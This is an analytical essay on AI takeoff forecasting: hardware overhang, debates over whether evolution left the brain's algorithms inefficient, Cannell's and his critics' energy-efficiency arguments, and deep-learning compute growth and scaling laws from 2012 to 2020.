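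1. Within several decades, cheap computers will have more processing power than the human brain.
2. Once such computers are cheap, researchers will probably develop the software for human-level AI within two decades.
3. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

Sandberg (2010) summarised the talk the next day in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer*. He found the hardware forecast plausible but thought the second step was weak, because having a fast computer does not mean knowing how to program it. He and Shulman had looked at how much hardware improvements had helped AI in practice. They had allowed some impressive gains in chess, computer vision and text processing, but software improvements often seemed to give bigger jumps. Hardware had become a billion times as powerful since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without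 an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. By Moravec's account, most AI researchers benefited little from the growth in hardware until 1990, halfway through the period. There is also no common scale for comparing a billionfold increase in speed with an increase in intelligence.

Sandberg's explanation is that AI depends on a series of rare inventions. One invention may build on another, and researchers have to design an experiment, run it and see the result before they can go on, so extra people help less than one would expect. Ten thousand researchers working for one year probably cannot match a thousand working for ten years, although both groups put in 10,000 researcher-years.

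The rest of the argument compares two cases. In the first, people know, or nearly know, how to write the software and are waiting for hardware. They will build the first human-level AI as soon as anyone can afford a big enough computer. It will use nearly all of that computer, leaving no hardware to run many copies. The AI's contribution to further research will therefore grow at first only about as fast as hardware does.

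In the second case, the hardware is ready but a necessary idea is missing. Chip makers keep producing faster computers in the meantime, because they sell them for other purposes. By the time somebody has the idea, computers are much faster than the AI requires, so its builders can immediately run many copies, or a faster or larger version. The world could go very suddenly from having no human-level AI to having a great deal of it.

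People who think the software is easy should therefore expect AI to arrive early and develop gradually, while those who think the software is hard should expect AI to arrive late and all at once. Sandberg concludes that it "looks like it is hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity". He also calls the argument very general and "maybe not too deep".

The argument requires only that computers become fast enough before the software exists, not that the computers of 2010 already were. Anyone who accepts the claim about existing computers must therefore accept that this condition has been met. If a midsize cluster could have run a superhuman mind in 2008, the hardware surplus had already started to accumulate, and it grew each year that the right program was missing.

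Sandberg thought a late, sudden arrival of AI would be dangerous. Most societies would be unprepared after years of disappointing results, there would be little time to make the AIs safe, and whoever was first would have strong incentives to cut corners. He considered removing the software limits earlier, but presumed this would be very hard, since otherwise somebody would have done it. He also mentioned slowing hardware growth, but asked who would want to do that. Another possibility was to speed up the development of brain emulation, although a long delay in the neuroscience could produce the same hardware surplus there.

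His two cases leave out other limits. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* quotes a list of seven possible bottlenecks that Sandberg himself drew up. The list includes software complexity and hardware supply, but also investment and the need to gather information through experiments in the world. A million copies of a scientist could read and calculate very quickly but would still have to wait for a cell culture to grow.

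### Hardware overhang

The surplus in the second case is called a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. Yudkowsky was using the term by 2008. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), called it a computing overhang and pointed out that copies of an AI could quickly outnumber people. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), treated a hardware overhang as one factor that could make the step from human-level AI to superintelligence fast.

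The number of copies a project can run is its available computing power divided by what one copy needs. Suppose a project can just afford to run one AI at human speed, and the computing power its budget buys doubles every eighteen months. Every eighteen months that the software is delayed then doubles the number of copies the project could run on the first day.

| Years between sufficient hardware and working software | Copies on the first day |
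|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 15 | about 1,000 |
| 30 | about 1 million |

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs. If a FLOP counts as an operation, the Roadrunner supercomputer, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, could have run ten minds at Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second, or a hundred at the lower limit in *Early retirement*. If McCarthy was right that a mind could run on something like a PDP-10, Roadrunner was fast enough to run a billion.

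Limited memory may reduce these numbers a great deal. By Moravec's estimates, Roadrunner was fast enough to run ten minds, but its 98 TB of memory was slightly less than the 100 TB that one mind needs. Copies with the same knowledge could share most of their memory and store only their recent experiences separately, but the machine would still need enough memory for one full copy.

Having more copies is also different from having a better mind. Sandberg assumes that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to its hardware, whether its builders use that hardware for speed, size or numbers. Yudkowsky did not think these were interchangeable. In the debate he said that four chimpanzees do not add up to a human, although a human brain is only about four times as large. Likewise, a thousand scientists who talk to one another are not the same as one scientist who has read everything they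 have. An overhang of a thousand copies could therefore be worth much more or much less than a thousand researchers, depending on whether the AI can use the hardware to think better.

Shulman had already described in November 2008 how copies might speed up research. His example was an emulation, a program that imitates a particular person's brain, and he used three quantities:

- *s*, the researcher-years that people and emulations have spent so far on improving the design
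- *h*, the hardware available to the project
- *e*, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run

If each unit of hardware can run *e* AI researchers, a project with *h* units has *h* × *e* researchers, and its accumulated research, *s*, grows by *h* × *e* each year. Better designs need less hardware per researcher, so *e* rises with *s*. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times as much hardware makes those intervals a tenth as long. If each further year of research improves *e* by less than the last, growth can become very slow. Shulman expected a government-backed project to have enough hardware to avoid this slowdown and go straight into explosive progress.

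He supposed that a copy would cost less to run than a highly paid human, and that a government could therefore run "many millions" of them on the nation's server farms. The second claim does not quite follow from the first. If each copy cost $100,000 a year, one million would use $100 billion worth of computing a year. To run many millions, the government would need either an extraordinary number of computers or copies that cost far less than the human's wage. His argument is much stronger if there is a large overhang than if emulations have only just become cheaper than people.

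Hanson objected that the model left out competitors. A profitable product makes its owner richer, but others with money can invest in research too, and the first project need not keep its emulations for its own use. Shulman answered that only the first project could turn money into cheap researchers, as long as it kept the design secret. Whether the overhang benefits one group or many therefore depends partly on how quickly the method leaks.

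### Many small insights and a wasteful first program

More basically, Hanson doubted that AI would arrive suddenly because he did not think powerful tools usually come from one missing idea. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people make better computer tools, which would then help them make still better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience of computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had the right ideas decades early and used its own tools, but did not become radically more productive. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

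Hanson doubted that a demonstration of modern software, brought back by time travel, would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate as a large community builds and uses the tools. If AI is like this, people will start with weak, expensive systems and improve them gradually while using them, and no single discovery will suddenly put a large surplus of hardware to use. AI could then arrive both late and smoothly, the combination that Sandberg found hard to defend.

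Yudkowsky thought intelligence was different because it was "mostly about architecture", and architecture was mostly about deep insights. His example was Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and effects that a program can use to calculate probabilities. He also thought the tools Engelbart's team built had improved only a small part of the team's work, whereas an AI could improve the mind making the improvements. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should have more of a cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

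Engelbart is only one case, and the people in his laboratory still had to do the thinking themselves, so his failure is limited evidence about a machine that could do it for them. But Yudkowsky had no example of a general mind that came from a few insights. Hanson's argument is about how people find programs and has little bearing on which programs are possible, since a program that took thousands of small insights to write could still run on a midsize cluster.

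The size of the overhang also depends on how wasteful the first working program is. If its builders need every computer they can afford to make it work, they have no surplus at first, even if a much smaller program would have worked. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this when he listed ways AI might develop. In one, a mind already used huge amounts of the available hardware, or made poor use of more, so a hundredfold increase would not set off an explosion. He thought this less likely than the alternatives but could not rule it out.

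If the first program is inefficient, the hardware overhang may only be delayed. Once engineers reduce the computation the program needs by a factor of a thousand, a computer that ran one copy can run a thousand, memory permitting. Hanson expected the makers of brain emulations to find several orders of magnitude of efficiency gains easily at first, and further gains to quickly become hard to find. If the easy gains take a decade, other groups have time to copy them and governments have time to respond. If the AI helps to find them and they take a month, the result is almost as abrupt as if the overhang had existed on the first day.

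## The argument that evolution left the brain's algorithms inefficient

How large an overhang can be depends on how much computation a well-designed mind needs. Yudkowsky expects it to need far less than a brain uses, because he thinks evolution gave the brain inefficient algorithms. He argued for this most fully in a 2021 dialogue between an imaginary Moravec and a character who shares his own first name. The dialogue is mainly an attack on forecasts that put a date on AGI, but in it Yudkowsky also says he is confident that someone who really understood minds could build one as powerful as a human's with fewer FLOP/s than the brain puts to good use. He thinks the brain's software is less than 1 per cent as efficient as the best possible, even without counting the advantages of chips over neurons.

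A hundredfold saving would not be enough for the boldest claims. Measured against Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second, an RTX 4090 is nearly fast enough already. A 90 MHz Pentium would need an algorithm about a million times as efficient as Moravec assumed, and an Intel 286 would need one a hundred million times as efficient. The argument for savings on this scale has five premises:

1. Neurons are slow, so the brain has to do many things at once that a fast processor could do one after another in fewer operations.
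2. Neurons are noisy, and exact hardware can imitate noisy hardware more cheaply than the reverse.
3. General intelligence is recent, so natural selection has had little time to refine it.
4. Selection works by small changes to existing structures, and it never favoured animals for being good at science or programming.
5. Part of the brain serves the body and the senses, which an AI may not need.

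The first three are in Yudkowsky's dialogue. Byrnes discusses the other two in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, but he is skeptical that an AI should be dramatically more efficient than a brain.

### Slow neurons and long chains of steps

Yudkowsky again relies on the hundred-step rule, which limits quick mental processes to about a hundred steps in sequence. Neurons usually fire at most about 200 times a second, and most fire far less often, though a few rare types, such as those bats use for echolocation, can reach 1,000. He argues that one fast processor can do the work of a thousand slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but a thousand slow processors often can't do the work of the fast one, because a later step may need the result of an earlier one. A programmer who can use long chains of steps therefore never needs more operations than one who can't, and may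 need far fewer. Yudkowsky imagines having to build a spreadsheet on a computer that runs at 100 Hz. The spreadsheet might need a billion processors looking up stored answers, but that would not show that spreadsheets take a lot of computation.

How much work a long chain of steps saves depends on the task. Suppose a program has to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million. To finish in one step, it must make a million comparisons at once. In two steps, it can check every thousandth name and then the thousand names in the right gap, which takes about 2,000 comparisons. In twenty steps, it can halve the list each time and needs only twenty comparisons, 50,000 times fewer than in one step. A longer chain saves no work in adding up a million numbers, which takes 999,999 additions whether a machine does them one by one or adds pairs simultaneously in twenty rounds.

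But twenty steps are well within the brain's limit of a hundred. The brain is at a disadvantage only on tasks where a chain of hundreds or millions of steps saves work, and nobody knows how much of thinking consists of such tasks.

The speed advantage of chips over neurons is also much smaller on the slowest machines, which need it most. A 2 GHz processor takes ten million times as many steps per second as a neuron, but a 286 takes only about 5,000 times as many. A 286 does one thing at a time, so half a million instructions is all the work it can do in the half second in which a neuron can fire a hundred times.

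Jacob Cannell, an engineer who runs a market for rented graphics processors, starts from similar facts and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). People take between a tenth of a second and a second to recognise a complex image. Each stage of processing takes about 10 milliseconds, so there is time for only ten to a hundred stages. Cannell takes this as evidence that the brain has found circuits with almost as few stages as possible. He also thinks neurons are slow because slowness saves energy. A machine built like a brain but running a thousand times faster would use about 10 kilowatts instead of 10 watts.

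A circuit with few stages is quick for its clock speed, but it isn't necessarily efficient, because each stage may contain an enormous number of operations, as in the one-step search. An AI can also draw 10 kilowatts from the mains, which an animal can't get from food.

Cannell makes a better objection in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). A modern chip has around 100 billion transistors. In one clock cycle it can either run a single step of an ordinary program or perform tens or even hundreds of thousands of low-precision FLOP. An algorithm that needs a hundred thousand times fewer operations but has to do them one at a time might therefore run no faster on such a chip. This matters a lot for the claim about a graphics card, but much less for a 286 or a 1995 Pentium, which had little parallel circuitry to waste.

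Byrnes gives the most concrete example of how slow neurons make the brain inefficient. He thinks the whole cerebellum, which has about four fifths of the brain's neurons, is a workaround for how slowly neurons pass on signals. If he is right, a fast computer could do without it. That would cut the computation needed by a factor of five if every neuron needed the same amount, but by less if the computation depends on the number of synapses, because the cerebellum has a smaller share of those.

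### Noisy neurons and exact chips

Yudkowsky illustrates the effect of noise with the addition of two 16-bit whole numbers. Neurons could presumably add them exactly, but this would take more synapses than a chip needs transistors, because synapses are unreliable. A chip imitating a noisy process can calculate the result and add a random number if the noise matters.

A chip does save operations on exact arithmetic, but most of what the brain does is probably not exact arithmetic. *Brain Efficiency* cites measurements in which synapses in one brain region have an average precision of about 5 bits, and research in which artificial neural networks need 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn well. According to Cannell, when a synapse receives a signal, it does something like one low-precision multiplication and addition. A chip also needs one multiplication and one addition for this, so its exactness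 doesn't reduce the number of operations.

A program could use fewer operations than the brain where many neurons do the same job to average out their errors. If the errors are independent, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of neurons, so it takes a hundred neurons to produce a signal ten times as accurate as one neuron's. A program could replace all hundred with one number. Removing this redundancy, which Bostrom mentioned in 1998, could save a lot of computation, but only if the redundancy is common throughout the brain.

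Some of the brain's duplication comes from learning the same thing in many places, not from noise. The first visual area of the cortex has, by Byrnes's rough count, hundreds of thousands of small columns, each handling a tiny part of the field of view. Each column has to learn to detect edges for itself, whereas a program can learn one edge detector and use it everywhere. The program therefore needs less memory and training, but it still has to apply the detector to every part of the image, so running it takes about as much compute.

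### Wasted energy and wasted operations

Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. Neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after every spike, and in his dialogue Yudkowsky estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the limit. He doesn't show how he got the figure. At 10 watts, the limit would allow about 3 × 10²¹ erasures a second, so his figure implies that the brain performs the equivalent of about 7 × 10¹⁵ erasures a second.

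Yudkowsky contrasts neurons with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel. The enzyme is more than 1.5 billion years old and may be close to perfectly efficient. Neurons are younger and far more wasteful, and general intelligence is younger still, so he expects the software behind it to be wasteful too.

As an analogy this has some force, but the half million does not measure wasted operations. The brain's power consumption is the product of two numbers:

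power = operations per second × energy per operation

Yudkowsky's figure is about the energy per operation, whereas the claim that existing computers suffice is about the number of operations. Copying the brain's algorithm onto a chip would change the energy per operation but not the number of operations. Likewise, a new laptop may use a hundredth of the energy of an old one to run the same program, but it still performs the same number of operations.

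Byrnes gives the example of an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signal. The axon's pumps use energy in proportion to its length, but the axon only moves a bit from one place to another, without computing anything. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ *kT* of energy. If energy were a measure of computation, each spike would represent millions of unavoidable FLOP, which Byrnes doesn't believe.

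Spikes use a lot of energy, which may even have made the brain's algorithms more efficient. An animal that can do the same thinking with fewer spikes needs less food, so selection should favour it. Cannell notes that neurons firing at low rates convey more information per spike, which saves energy.

### The dispute over the half million

Cannell also disputes the figure itself. In *Brain Efficiency* he estimates the least energy that a brain-sized computer could use, in three steps:

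1. A bit stored with only the minimum energy is as likely to be wrong as right. A reliable one needs about 50 times as much, or 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules).
2. Most of the brain is wiring. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, and assumes that a signal has to pay for its bit again at every tile. For the whole brain this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.
3. A synapse that multiplies with 8-bit precision by analogue means needs about 100,000 charged particles. For all synapses together this is again between 0.1 and 1 watt.

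Since the brain uses about 10 watts, he concludes that it is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell works out what a millionfold improvement on the brain's energy efficiency would mean. At 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second and 10 watts, each operation uses about 600,000 electronvolts. A millionth of that is 0.6 electronvolts, less than he thinks a single reliable bit requires. He concludes that Yudkowsky is either wrong or thinking of reversible computers, which would recover most of the energy they use but which nobody knows how to build on a useful scale.

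A few days before that post, the LessWrong member DaemonicSigil criticised Cannell's energy estimate in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). A computer may need the extra energy to hold a bit reliably, but in principle it can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. It also doesn't have to multiply by analogue means, and the minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication is less than 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. DaemonicSigil accepts that engineers may never build a computer close to these limits, but says that would be a limit of engineering rather than thermodynamics. Cannell answered that he had always meant conventional computers and agreed that he should say so more consistently.

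Readers then put up prize money for technical checks of Cannell's essay, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reports the outcome. One winner, who writes as spxtr, calculated the losses in an ordinary coaxial cable 100 metres long. With a 1-watt input at 5 GHz, the cable loses 906 milliwatts as heat and can carry about 160 billion bits a second. That is less than 0.06 femtojoules (6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules) per bit per millimetre, whereas Cannell had put the minimum at about 10 femtojoules. Byrnes, another winner, rejected the idea that a bit is copied from tile to tile along a wire, because when the voltage rises at one end of a short wire on a chip, it rises along the whole wire at practically the same time.

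Yudkowsky had a simpler objection, which spxtr quotes. With each spike at a synapse, the cell irreversibly moves about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter and thousands of ions. He couldn't see how such a system could be within even a factor of a thousand of the limit. Cannell says that analogue precision requires about that many particles, which is reasonable for a synapse but doesn't address DaemonicSigil's digital alternative. The organiser of the prize, a self-described layman who had earlier given a talk on Cannell's view, came to think the tile model "likely invalid", though he still found much of Cannell's discussion of design trade-offs sensible.

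Cannell's critics seem to have the stronger argument about the physics. But the physics matters little to Yudkowsky's position on the number of operations, whichever side is right. As a commenter on DaemonicSigil's post told Cannell, rewriting a program does not change the thermodynamic efficiency of the machine it runs on. Cannell replied that he has a separate argument about software, which he called "softer and less quantitative".

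### How long selection had to work

Brains have existed for about half a billion years. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only about six million years ago, so natural selection has had roughly a hundredth as much time to work on whatever is special about human thought as on brains in general.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that better minds don't require exponentially more design work, because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits in a footnote that the comparison is "incredibly oversimplified". It also bears on efficiency, because further gains should have become very slow if the brain's design had been close to the best possible, and apparently they hadn't. But brains also grew over this period, so some of the gain came from more computing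 power rather than better use of it.

Cannell doubts that human intelligence involves a new mechanism. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) he describes the human brain as an ordinary primate brain that is about three times as large and spends about three times as long learning. In his view, this was enough for language, and language let people pass on what they had learned. He concludes that the learning algorithm is ancient and only culture is new. As evidence that the design is good, he points out that primates, whales and elephants evolved large brains separately.

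The main disagreement between Cannell and Yudkowsky is whether general intelligence is an enlarged version of something old or a recent invention. If it is old, as Cannell argues, selection had half a billion years to refine the algorithm, and the premise fails. If it is recent, as Yudkowsky argues, the algorithm could be very inefficient, but a short period of selection does not show how inefficient.

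Differences between people are some evidence of room for improvement. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* asked why software could not extend whatever advantage Einstein had over an average person, since his brain did not perform more FLOP. Cannell replied that human ability seems to level off at the top. About 100 billion people have lived, and he saw no sign that any was ten times as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. He suspected that harmful mutations hold most people back. Another commenter objected that genetic studies suggest the differences come instead from many common gene variants with small effects. If so, the best combination has probably never occurred in anyone. On either account, the typical brain is not at its limit, but nobody knows how to convert the difference between a good physicist and a great one into FLOP/s.

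### What selection did not favour

Cannell himself accepts part of the case about science and programming. In a footnote to *Brain Efficiency*, he restricts his conclusion to tasks that mattered in nature, such as vision, and calls the case for inefficiency "quite strong" for recent ones like multiplying large numbers. Someone who takes ten seconds to multiply two two-digit numbers in their head has used 10¹⁵ operations by Moravec's estimate, while a processor can do it with one instruction. In another footnote, Cannell excludes the methods people learn for doing physics or designing algorithms, which an AI scientist would need.

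Board games also need far less computation than a brain performs. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who said in 2018 that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess much better than a human. Byrnes checked this against AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. He thinks a network of this kind has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano expected science to make better use of the human brain than chess does, but said it wasn't clear how much better. He found it conceivable that a mind no cleverer than a crow would outdo people at science and engineering if it were designed for them.

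Cannell's explanation is that chess and Go are so simple that a small network can capture everything worth knowing about them. Most of a brain's capacity is useless in these games, whereas the real world is complicated enough to occupy a network of any size. A commenter objected that programs also beat people at Dota 2, a video game far more complicated than Go, and asked how complex a task has to be before brains catch up. Dota 2 is still much simpler than a laboratory, though. These games show that people can be very inefficient at a task they find difficult, but this may not be true of science, which also requires broad knowledge of the world.

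The other half of the premise is that selection can only modify what already exists, which tends to produce awkward designs. According to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Yudkowsky sees the brain as a mess of special-purpose mechanisms, a view Cannell traces to the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides. Cannell thinks the cortex is mostly one general learning system. If nerves from the ears reach the part that normally handles vision, it learns to process sound. He also warns against assuming that odd designs are bad ones. He cites research finding that the retina of humans and other vertebrates, which has its wiring in the path of the light, is at least as good as the reverse arrangement, though people often call it a blunder of evolution. The warning is fair, but a well-designed eye is little evidence that the brain reasons efficiently.

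### The case that evolution found a good algorithm

Cannell argues that evolution and engineers have arrived at the same solution in software. Evolution repeatedly found similar designs over hundreds of millions of years. Researchers later found that large neural networks worked best, and networks trained on natural images develop edge detectors like those in the visual cortex. Cannell concludes that a dramatically better method, if one exists, must be rare and extremely hard to find. He compares this with video games, where programmers took only a few years to reach the limits of each new generation of hardware, and where even a very clever engineer is unlikely to get a modern game engine running on an old Atari console.

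The agreement between brains and neural networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers took the idea of neural networks from the brain. Evolution and researchers may both have settled on a good method that is easy to find and missed a much more efficient one. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post complained that Cannell has no complete argument about software for general reasoning. Cannell shows that human vision uses few stages and then turns to the success of deep learning. The analogy with video games is also imperfect, because game programmers know how to write the program they want and only have to make it faster.

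In a footnote to *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell writes that he has found potential improvements to the brain's software of "perhaps a few" orders of magnitude here and there, though he thinks AI will need much of that improvement just to reach a powerful general intelligence.

Other people put more weight on how well the brain learns. If evolution tuned the brain's learning algorithm over millions of lifetimes, a view that Byrnes mostly rejects, AI would remain less efficient than the brain for a long time. The small amount of data people need gives this view some support. In 2022 Cannell estimated that an older person has taken in about 10 billion words, and that language models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many to match human performance. But people also learn by seeing and touching things, so counting only words understates the data they use. An algorithm that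 learns from little data may also still need a lot of computation.

Millions of lifetimes of selection also produce much less learning than millions of lifetimes of study. Selection depends mainly on how many offspring an animal leaves, and nearly everything else the animal experienced is lost. Cannell himself remarks that more intelligent people have only slightly more children than average and that new mutations work against any gain. Evolution could still have found a learning method that is hard to rediscover. That would raise discovery compute, but it wouldn't show how much computation the method needs once found.

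### Byrnes's middle position

Byrnes thinks the brain's main algorithm is good. When people suggest a better way to organise intelligence, he usually thinks the brain already does it or that the brain's way is superior. He therefore doesn't expect efficiency to improve by orders of magnitude just from removing bad design. He thinks the material the algorithm runs on matters more. The same high-level algorithm can run on neurons or on silicon, just as one program can run on processors with different instruction sets, and one of the two may suit it much better.

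This could make the algorithm more efficient on a chip, as with the cerebellum, or less efficient. A brain stores each connection's strength in the synapse that uses it, while a graphics card has to fetch the values from separate memory. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a card would use about 300 kilowatts just to fetch all the connection strengths in a brain-sized network a hundred times a second. The estimate relies partly on Cannell's tile model, so the exact figure is doubtful. But moving data is a real problem, and Cannell doubts for similar reasons that a single card has enough memory. Byrnes replies that a person thinking one thought uses only a small part of what they know, so a program may not need to fetch everything.

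Byrnes thinks that leaving out functions an AI does not need, such as smell, might save "a factor of 2 or something". Even removing nine tenths of the brain would save only a factor of ten. Saving a factor of a million would mean keeping about 80,000 of its 80 billion neurons, less than a tenth of what a honey bee has. He expects a larger saving, of uncertain size, from adapting the brain's architecture to scientific work, because people have hardly evolved since they invented science.

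### How large a saving each premise supports

| Premise | Saving with some evidence behind it | Could it be many orders of magnitude? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow neurons | up to about 5, if a computer can do without the cerebellum | yes, if much of thinking resembles a search that long chains of steps shorten |
| Noisy neurons | none per signal, and perhaps 100 wherever neurons average out their errors | only if such averaging is very common |
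| Little time for selection | no number | it makes waste more likely but doesn't indicate how much |
| No selection for science or programming | about 10¹⁵ for mental arithmetic, with no number for science | yes, if science is more like arithmetic than like vision |
| Body and senses | about 2 | no |

Not all of these savings apply to Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴. He timed robot-vision programs that already ran on fast, exact, mostly serial computers, so for work that resembles vision, his figure already reflects most of the savings from avoiding slow, noisy neurons. The full savings apply only to estimates based on simulating the brain, such as Bostrom's 10¹⁷.

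To get well below 10¹⁴ operations per second, a programmer would need better methods for memory, planning and reasoning, abilities for which Moravec had no programs to time. Long chains of steps and the lack of selection for science both give some reason to expect such methods, but neither provides an estimate for general thinking. If the brain's software is 1 per cent efficient, which is Yudkowsky's upper limit, the requirement falls to 10¹². If Cannell's "few" orders of magnitude means three, it falls to 10¹¹, still about a thousand times the speed of the Pentium and a hundred thousand times that of the 286.

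## 2012 to 2020: deep learning advances with more computing power

The most successful AI researchers of the 2010s worked on deep learning and kept using more computation, while a few people argued about how little a mind might need. A deep-learning program consists of many layers of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons. It adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units until its answers fit a large set of examples.

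The breakthrough came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs. Researchers had used its two main methods since the 1980s. Backpropagation, used to train layered networks, works out how much each connection contributed to an error. Convolutional networks apply the same small feature detector to every part of an image. AlexNet added some newer techniques, but the bigger changes were the ImageNet dataset of 1.2 million labelled photographs and graphics cards fast enough to process it ninety times.

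Training AlexNet took five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards with 3 GB of memory each. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a program had five guesses at the main object in each picture. The winning entry, which averaged the predictions of several such networks, missed 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. AlexNet's builders said that the cards' memory and the training time they would tolerate mainly limited the network's size, and they expected to get better results simply by waiting for faster cards and bigger datasets.

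In 1976 Moravec claimed that researchers already knew methods that would work with enough computing power, and McCarthy called this false. McCarthy was probably right about 1976. But by about 1990 Moravec's description fitted image recognition quite well, since researchers had a workable method and lacked the data and hardware to show that it worked. The hardware they lacked was modest, since AlexNet used consumer graphics cards of the kind Hall had priced in 2009.

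### A 300,000-fold increase in six years

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) measured how quickly training compute grew after AlexNet. It estimated the compute used to train well-known systems, either by counting operations or by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the training time and the fraction of peak speed that programs usually reach. Both methods give about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet. OpenAI aimed for estimates correct to within a factor of two or three.

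The computation used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, as chip performance did, it would have grown only sevenfold. Specialised chips account for some of the difference, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics cards, while the large ones from 2014 to 2016 used ten to a hundred.

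So a lot of the growth did not depend on faster computers. A rich laboratory could have bought thousands of graphics cards in 2012, but nobody yet knew how to train one network on so many, and few people thought it worth the money. The 300,000-fold increase is therefore more compatible than it might seem with the mildest version of the claim, that the world's largest computers are already powerful enough.

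OpenAI later added older systems, back to the perceptron of 1959, and found that their training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. This seems to conflict with Moravec's account, in which the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. But total training compute can grow without faster computers if people run them for longer, and OpenAI intended its estimates for the older systems to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

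The figures also changed how people divided credit for progress between algorithms and computation. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post about the OpenAI analysis, discusses researcher Ben Garfinkel's argument that if better results come from both better algorithms and more computation, and computation grew much faster than people had realised, then algorithms deserve less credit than they were getting. The post's author thinks this is probably right, though one could also conclude that the results were more impressive than people had thought.

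In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) argued that such growth would soon become unaffordable. He also suggested, as a milestone, a training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 18 years, which should be enough for an adult's abilities if the algorithm is as good as the brain's. At Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second, that is about 6 × 10²² FLOP. AlphaGo Zero used roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP and could only play Go, so if Moravec's figure is right, AI by 2017 had enough computation but lacked a good enough algorithm. At Bostrom's higher figure of 10¹⁷ operations per second, the milestone is nearly 400 times the computation AlphaGo Zero used.

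Carey was right that the pace could not last. The largest language model of 2020 used about twice as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have used several hundred times as much. Later counts that covered many more systems showed that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010.

### A formula for error against compute

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues looked for a regular relation between computation and performance. They trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all later language models, to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in text from the web. The models had as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, and were trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens.

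They measured error by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always predicts the right token with certainty has a loss of zero. With plenty of data and a model of the best size for the budget, the loss *L* followed this formula:

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

Here *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a fitted constant, 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does in a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With one petaflop/s-day of training, the formula gives a loss of about 2.7, which is equivalent to picking the next token at random from 14 equally likely ones. With a thousand petaflop/s-days, the loss is about 1.9, equivalent to picking from six or seven.

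Because the exponent is very small, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much. Progress by scale alone therefore requires enormous increases in compute, which makes better algorithms very valuable. By the same formula, a method that lowers the loss by 11 per cent without any extra computation has the same effect as a tenfold increase in hardware.

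Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of the network hardly mattered. One with six very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The comparison covers only transformers of different proportions, so it doesn't show that only size counts, as people sometimes conclude. Some other kind of program might learn much more from the same computation. The formula is a fit to measurements of one method, and the researchers admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of why it held.

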